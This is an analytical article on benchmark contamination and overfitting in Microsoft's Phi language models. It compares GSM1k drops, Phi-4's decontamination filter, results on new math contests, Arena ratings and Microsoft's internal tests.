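| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
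| Phi-3-mini (128k) | 75.7 | 74.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Phi-3-medium (4k) | 87.4 | 85.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | 4.4 | -0.5 |

(4k and 128k are the lengths of text, in tokens, that each version can handle. The drops come from unrounded scores.)

The standard prompt contains five worked examples from GSM8K's training questions. The other prompt uses examples from elsewhere and phrases the answer differently. phi-1.5 drops by 5 points with either prompt, the clearest case of overfitting in the family. Phi-2's drop is about half as large with the second prompt as with the first. The Phi-3 results are much less stable. The 4k version of Phi-3-mini has the larger drop with one prompt, and the 128k version has the larger drop with the other. Nearly all the Phi-3 differences are in the same direction, but chance alone can easily shift them by a point or two, so they are weak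 evidence about any single Phi-3 model.

Zhang and colleagues name Phi and Mistral as the families that most consistently did better on GSM8K. But Yi-6B-Chat had the largest drop, 8 points, and Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped by 6.2, about as much as Phi-2. These figures come from the revised paper. The first preprint reported drops of up to 13%, a figure that people still cite.

The drops are also small compared with the Phi models' scores on the new problems. Phi-2 solved just over half of them, not far behind Llama 2 70B, which solved 54.4% and has more than 25 times as many parameters. phi-1.5 solved 27.4%, compared with 24.6% for Llama 2 13B. It scored more than twice as high as Llama 2 7B, the 7B model Microsoft had compared it with, which solved 11.6% with the same prompt. Overfitting made phi-1.5's arithmetic look better than it was, but most of its advantage over Llama 2 7B was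 real.

### Leaked questions or similar questions?

A drop on new problems doesn't reveal its cause. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of memorization by measuring how predictable each model found the GSM8K test questions:

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎)

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to each token xᵢ given the tokens before it, and c is the number of characters in the text. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to text it was trained on. If leakage caused the drops, the models with the highest values should have the largest drops.

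Models that predicted the test questions better tended to have larger drops in score. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two orderings agree perfectly, so some models have probably memorized part of the test. But Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model that learned mathematics from synthetic feedback on each step of its solutions, had one of the largest drops even though it didn't predict the questions especially well. The Llemma models predicted them very well and hardly dropped at all. Their developers had published the training data and reported a few GSM8K problems in it, so a little leakage doesn't necessarily raise a score.

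Zhang and colleagues therefore think that leaked questions are only part of the explanation. Developers may also collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose among versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Microsoft did the first with phi-1's exercises and the second when it chose the stopping point for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Both practices are possible without any test questions in the training data, and a search for n-grams would not detect them.

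### Microsoft's filter for Phi-4

Abdin and colleagues say that they improved decontamination for Phi-4 compared with earlier Phi models. They checked the training data against 20 benchmarks, including GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU, MATH and GPQA. The filter first looks for any run of 13 words that a training text shares with a test question. It ignores common phrases such as "logically equivalent", "contradictory" and the other stock options of multiple-choice logic questions, because these would flag many innocent texts. If it finds no match, it counts shared runs of seven words and computes

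overlap = shared runs / min(runs in the training text, runs in the test question)

A high enough overlap also marks the text as contaminated.

In the report's example, a test question asks for the weight of a new man who replaces a 53 kg rower in a boat and raises the average weight. A training problem describes the same boat with the same numbers but asks how many rowers there are. The filter catches the training problem, which has an overlap of 0.39 with the test question as well as a 13-word match. The filter can therefore detect a slightly altered question, but it would miss a version about a basketball team with different weights.

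Abdin and colleagues admit that their decontamination methods don't catch every case, "including rephrasing", and that this leaves some uncertainty about how far the model generalizes. This limitation matters more for Phi-4 than it would for most models, because rewriting text is central to how Microsoft made its data. If the source material contained a test question, a model could have reworded it so that the filter wouldn't detect it. The team did decontaminate the questions it collected, which lowers that risk.

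### New mathematics contests

Microsoft's better evidence against a leak comes from the November 2024 AMC 10 and AMC 12, American school mathematics contests held after the team had collected all of Phi-4's training data. Each paper has 25 multiple-choice questions, and the four papers contain 78 different questions in total. The team tested Phi-4 on them only after it had chosen the final training settings. Phi-4 scored higher than the other models of its size and beat some much larger leading models. The comparison leaves out reasoning models such as the 32B QwQ, which averaged 124.5 points out of 150 but used four times as many tokens as Phi-4.

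Abdin and colleagues disclose that they had three candidates for the final model and had seen the scores of the other two when they chose. All three averaged above 89 points, so the choice can't have made much difference. At 6 points per correct answer, 89 points is about 15 right answers out of 25. Phi-4 could not have reached that score by recalling leaked questions, so leakage is unlikely to explain its high score on MATH. The contests don't show whether leakage raised its scores in coding or general knowledge, though, and Phi-4 may still be unusually good at competition problems because it trained on so many of them.

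Microsoft tested the reasoning models on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the team had finalized the training data. The 2024 AIME was already public by then, and the team had filtered its questions out of the data. A model that had memorized the 2024 questions should do much worse on the 2025 contest.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74.6 | 63.1 | 11.5 |
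| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 81.3 | 78.0 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69.3 | 51.5 | 17.8 |
| o1 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 3.2 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 88.0 | 82.5 | 5.5 |

All six models did worse in 2025, and Abdin and colleagues note that that year's contest is harder for most models than earlier ones. The two Phi models' drops are within the range of the others'. The "plus" version lost only 3.3 points, the equivalent of one question, even though the team had picked it for its 2024 score. Averaging over many runs removes most of the luck in a model's answers, but scores still depend on which questions happen to be in the contest.

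HMMT, another student competition, gives a similar picture. On its February 2025 problems Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 53.6% and DeepSeek-R1 41.7%.

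## Do the benchmark scores carry over to other uses?

The scores carry over only in part. When people vote on anonymous answers, Phi models tend to rank below models with similar exam scores, and Phi-4 did poorly at following instructions and recalling facts in Microsoft's own tests. But Phi-4 outscored a competing model of the same size on questions that Microsoft wrote and never published, so its strengths aren't confined to public benchmarks.

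### Aiming the data at a kind of question

A team that generates its own training text can choose subjects and formats that match well-known benchmarks. Critics raised this possibility about phi-1.5 because Microsoft never published the list of 20,000 topics behind its textbooks. Li and colleagues wrote that the work took "strategic topic selection" and an understanding of gaps in knowledge. If the team found those gaps by looking at benchmark scores, the topics would have shifted towards what the benchmarks test, even if nobody intended it, but outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

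The format of the text matters too. Microsoft recommended phi-1.5 for prompts written as questions, chats or code, yet Li and colleagues stressed that it had no instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to respond to requests. If the textbooks were full of questions and answers, phi-1.5 had already been trained on that format, which gave it an advantage over OPT-1.3B, a Meta model of the same size trained on ordinary text.

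An outside researcher therefore tried phi-1.5 on other kinds of text. The first test measured perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎))

N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. On The Pile, a large collection of text from many sources, phi-1.5's perplexity averaged 2.1 times that of OPT-1.3B and 3.5 times that of Llama 2 7B. Phi-1.5 did relatively well only on GitHub and Stack Exchange, which resemble its coding data.

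In the second test, phi-1.5 had to complete 120 explanations of internet slang, such as what "GTG" means. It scored 0.158 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer. Falcon-RW-1B, the web-trained model Microsoft used for comparison, scored 0.228.

Neither test is a fair measure of reasoning. Predicting ordinary text puts a textbook-trained model at a disadvantage, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, and OPT's training data included parts of The Pile. The comparison with Llama 2 is even less reliable because that model divides text into different tokens. The slang test is small, and BLEU can penalize a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference answer. phi-1.5 is evidently narrower than its exam scores suggest. But almost any set of textbooks would lack slang, so its absence isn't evidence that Microsoft had the benchmarks in mind.

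### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study this kind of preparation and don't regard it as cheating. They compare it to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. Runners who trained this way were better prepared, and the organizers let everyone do it rather than trying to ban it. For benchmarks, they propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing them.

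They tested 56 base models (models without chat training), from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted the scores to

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N + r

A is the score, r is the score from guessing, C is the training computation, and c is the amount of computation at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

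The researchers then trained all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing them on MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing them on GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, whose advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

Changing only the format had a similar effect. HellaSwag normally compares the probabilities a model assigns to different endings, and in that format the newer models led by about 1 point. When the researchers listed the same endings as lettered options, the lead grew to 11 points. The newer models' advantage was mostly in answering multiple-choice questions. Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation, since they should have helped in both formats.

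The study includes no Phi model among its 56 base models or the 36 chat models in a follow-up, so it doesn't show how much of Phi's lead would remain. But there are signs that the problem applies to Phi. The rowing problem that Microsoft's filter caught for Phi-4 came from Orca-Math, one of the two datasets that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used as mathematics practice. Phi-1.5's synthetic data also helped on MMLU, which uses lettered options, but not on HellaSwag, which normally doesn't. However, the data helped even more on WinoGrande, which doesn't normally use lettered options either.

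The experiment would be worth running on phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B, because phi-1.5 took only about a seventieth as much computation to train. If the two still had similar scores after equal practice, better data would be the likely reason. If Llama 2 pulled well ahead, the textbooks had probably given phi-1.5 a head start in answering test questions. That head start would still be useful to someone who wants a small model for exactly those tasks and doesn't plan to train it further.

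### What users' votes show

Arena has no fixed questions to prepare for. A user submits any prompt, gets answers from two randomly selected anonymous models and picks a favourite, as Willison (2025) explains. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) first turned these votes into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe the later method, a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that best predict all the votes together. On Arena's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

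P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a model's rating. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

The ratings below are for hard prompts only and come from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) as of 16 October 2025. The MMLU scores for the last five models are from Abdin and colleagues. For the first two, Microsoft reported 69% for Phi-3-mini, and when that model joined Arena, saishf noted in the forum post *Lmsys Leaderboard Update! Impressive MMLU Scores* that it was only 0.3 points behind Llama 3 8B.

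| Model | Parameters | MMLU (%) | Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (4k) | 3.8B | 69 | 1147 ± 9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8B | about 69 | 1214 ± 6 |
| Phi-3-medium (4k) | 14B | 77.9 | 1208 ± 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | not public | 81.8 | 1306 ± 5 |
| Phi-4 | 14B | 84.8 | 1272 ± 8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 72B | 85.3 | 1312 ± 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70B | 86.3 | 1317 ± 5 |

By the formula, Phi-3-mini would win about 40% of votes against Llama 3 8B, though their MMLU scores were nearly identical. Phi-3-medium scored about 9 points higher than Llama 3 8B on MMLU, but voters rated the two about the same. Microsoft's claim that Phi-3-mini rivals GPT-3.5 also looks generous, since two later versions of GPT-3.5 had ratings of 1221 and 1222.

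Phi-4 did better. It would win about 44% of votes against Qwen 2.5 72B, which has five times as many parameters, and its rating was level with that of the older Llama 3 70B (1275). But its rating isn't exceptional for a model of its size. Google's Gemma 3 12B, a slightly smaller model released three months later, was rated 1329, with a wide margin of error of 18 points. LMArena's overall *Text Arena* ratings, which cover all kinds of prompts, were no better for Phi on 5 December 2025: 1255 for Phi-4, 1223 for Llama 3 8B and 1198 for Phi-3-medium.

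One explanation is that exams miss weaknesses that show up when people ask whatever they like. The other is that voters reward qualities Microsoft didn't aim for, such as a pleasant style and broad knowledge.

Style clearly matters to some extent. In *Lmsys Chat Arena*, a forum thread about Phi-3-mini, a user was astonished by how well such a small model performed but complained that it kept adding unwanted information to its answers. Microsoft's June 2024 update, which changed only the model's later training, had a rating of 1170, 23 points higher than the original. Developers can also tune a model for Arena. In a 2025 interview quoted by Willison, Mark Zuckerberg said that the public version of Meta's model had no such tuning and was therefore "further down".

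Breadth of ability also matters. In LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* from mid-October 2025, Phi-4 ranked 155th overall, 117th in mathematics and 154th in creative writing. Google's Gemma 2 27B had the opposite profile, ranking 133rd overall, 142nd in mathematics and 82nd in creative writing. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for someone who wants help with equations. But 117th is still a modest place for a model that outscored GPT-4o on MATH. Style and breadth seem to account for some of the gap between Phi's exam scores and its ratings, but I'd be surprised if they accounted for all of it.

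### What Microsoft's own tests show

Some results in the Phi-4 report don't depend on voters' taste. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Phi-4 scored 63.0%, against 78.7% for Qwen 2.5 14B and 80.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Abdin and colleagues call this a real weakness and say that their synthetic data focused on questions and reasoning instead. They expect suitable synthetic data to fix it. Arena's users would also notice the other faults listed in the report: Phi-4 can get strict tables and bullet formats wrong, sometimes gives long answers to simple problems, and works best with a single question rather than a conversation.

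PhiBench is closer to a test of general ability. Microsoft's team wrote its questions and kept them unpublished. The tasks include debugging and explaining code and finding errors in proofs, as well as the usual problem-solving.

| Score (%) | Phi-4 | Qwen 2.5 14B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhiBench | 56.2 | 49.8 | 58.7 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| GPQA | 56.1 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 49.0 | 50.6 |
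| MATH | 80.4 | 75.6 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 74.6 |

Phi-4 leads GPT-4o on both public tests but trails it by 16 points on PhiBench. It also leads GPT-4o-mini by 15 points on GPQA but falls slightly behind it on PhiBench. The tests cover different skills, so these changes in ranking don't measure overfitting the way GSM1k does. But the team used PhiBench to choose Phi-4's data mixture and training settings, which should have favoured Phi-4 if anything. Phi-4 does better against Qwen 2.5 14B, a model of the same size, keeping a lead of more than 6 points on PhiBench.

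ArenaHard is meant to approximate Arena's harder prompts, but a GPT-4 model judges the answers instead of people. Phi-4 scored 56.7% after its initial chat training. Microsoft then trained it in two rounds on pairs of better and worse answers. The first round used pairs that differ in a single token, at points where the choice strongly affects the chance of a correct answer, and raised the score to 66.5%. The second used pairs judged mostly by GPT-4o and raised it to 75.4%. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge that the second method is particularly useful for a benchmark with a GPT-4 judge.

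Phi-4's final score is almost the same as GPT-4o's 75.6% and 10 points above Llama 3.3 70B's. But Arena's voting puts Llama 3.3 70B 45 points above Phi-4 on hard prompts. Phi-4's training may have suited its answers to a GPT-4 judge more than to people. That doesn't explain the gain of almost 10 points from the first round, which rewarded correct answers.

Phi-4's 3.0 on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, looks disastrous next to GPT-4o's 39.4, and is also lower than Phi-3's 7.6. Microsoft's explanation is that it taught the model to decline. The team asked Phi-4 trivia questions several times each, and where it was usually wrong, trained it to admit that it didn't know. SimpleQA's score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts:

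F = 2·(0.03 × 0.50) / (0.03 + 0.50) ≈ 0.057

The team gives the example of a model that answers 3% of questions correctly and 3% wrongly, and declines the rest. A model that guesses every time and gets 6% right scores slightly higher, at 0.060, despite getting the other 94% wrong. Most people would prefer the first model. The scoring method explains why Phi-4 ranks below Phi-3 and Qwen 2.5 14B (5.4), but not the gap to GPT-4o, which knows far more of the answers. Phi-4 still sometimes invents a biography when asked about a made-up person.

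### Practical tasks

In many uses of a small model, the user supplies the text, so stored knowledge matters less. Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 on this kind of use with HELMET, a set of tasks on long documents. With 16,000 tokens of text, Phi-4 scored well above Qwen 2.5 14B on answering questions about a document (36.0 to 29.7) and sorting items into categories from examples (77.0 to 67.6). It scored slightly lower on summarizing legal documents (40.5 to 42.3) and answering questions from retrieved Wikipedia pages (57.1 to 59.1). This is a good result for a 14B model, though GPT-4o-mini, which Phi-4 easily beats on GPQA, did at least as well on all four tasks.

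Microsoft's use of Phi in Windows and Edge is weaker evidence of quality, because on a user's device, using little memory and computing power matters more than ranking well against much larger models. Microsoft's switch to Aion Instruct shows that it preferred that model for the job, but not that Phi had failed at it.

### The comparison with gpt-oss

Phi is not the only model suspected of having scores that don't carry over to other uses. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*, Goedecke, an engineer at Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub who says he has no inside knowledge, argued that they resembled Phi in scoring very well on some benchmarks and poorly on SimpleQA. He thinks a team that generates its own data would be foolish not to match it to the benchmarks. He also suggests safety as a motive,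 because a company can't recall an open-weight model and controlled data makes it easier to keep harmful material out.

The link to Phi is a guess, based partly on Bubeck's move to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* describes the training data as mostly English text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, which neither confirms nor rules out a large synthetic share. Goedecke also says Phi was trained exclusively on synthetic data, which isn't true of Phi-4. He offers no tests of his own for the claim that Phi "disappoints in practice".

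Early users reported a similar unevenness. In his round-up *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found the models good at the kinds of reasoning they were built for but short on world knowledge, though he warned that many people had set them up incorrectly. Goedecke predicted that they would do much better on benchmarks than on real tasks. Two months later, gpt-oss-120b ranked 13th in mathematics and 92nd in creative writing on Arena, an even wider gap than Phi-4's. Yet it ranked 66th overall, ahead of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o.
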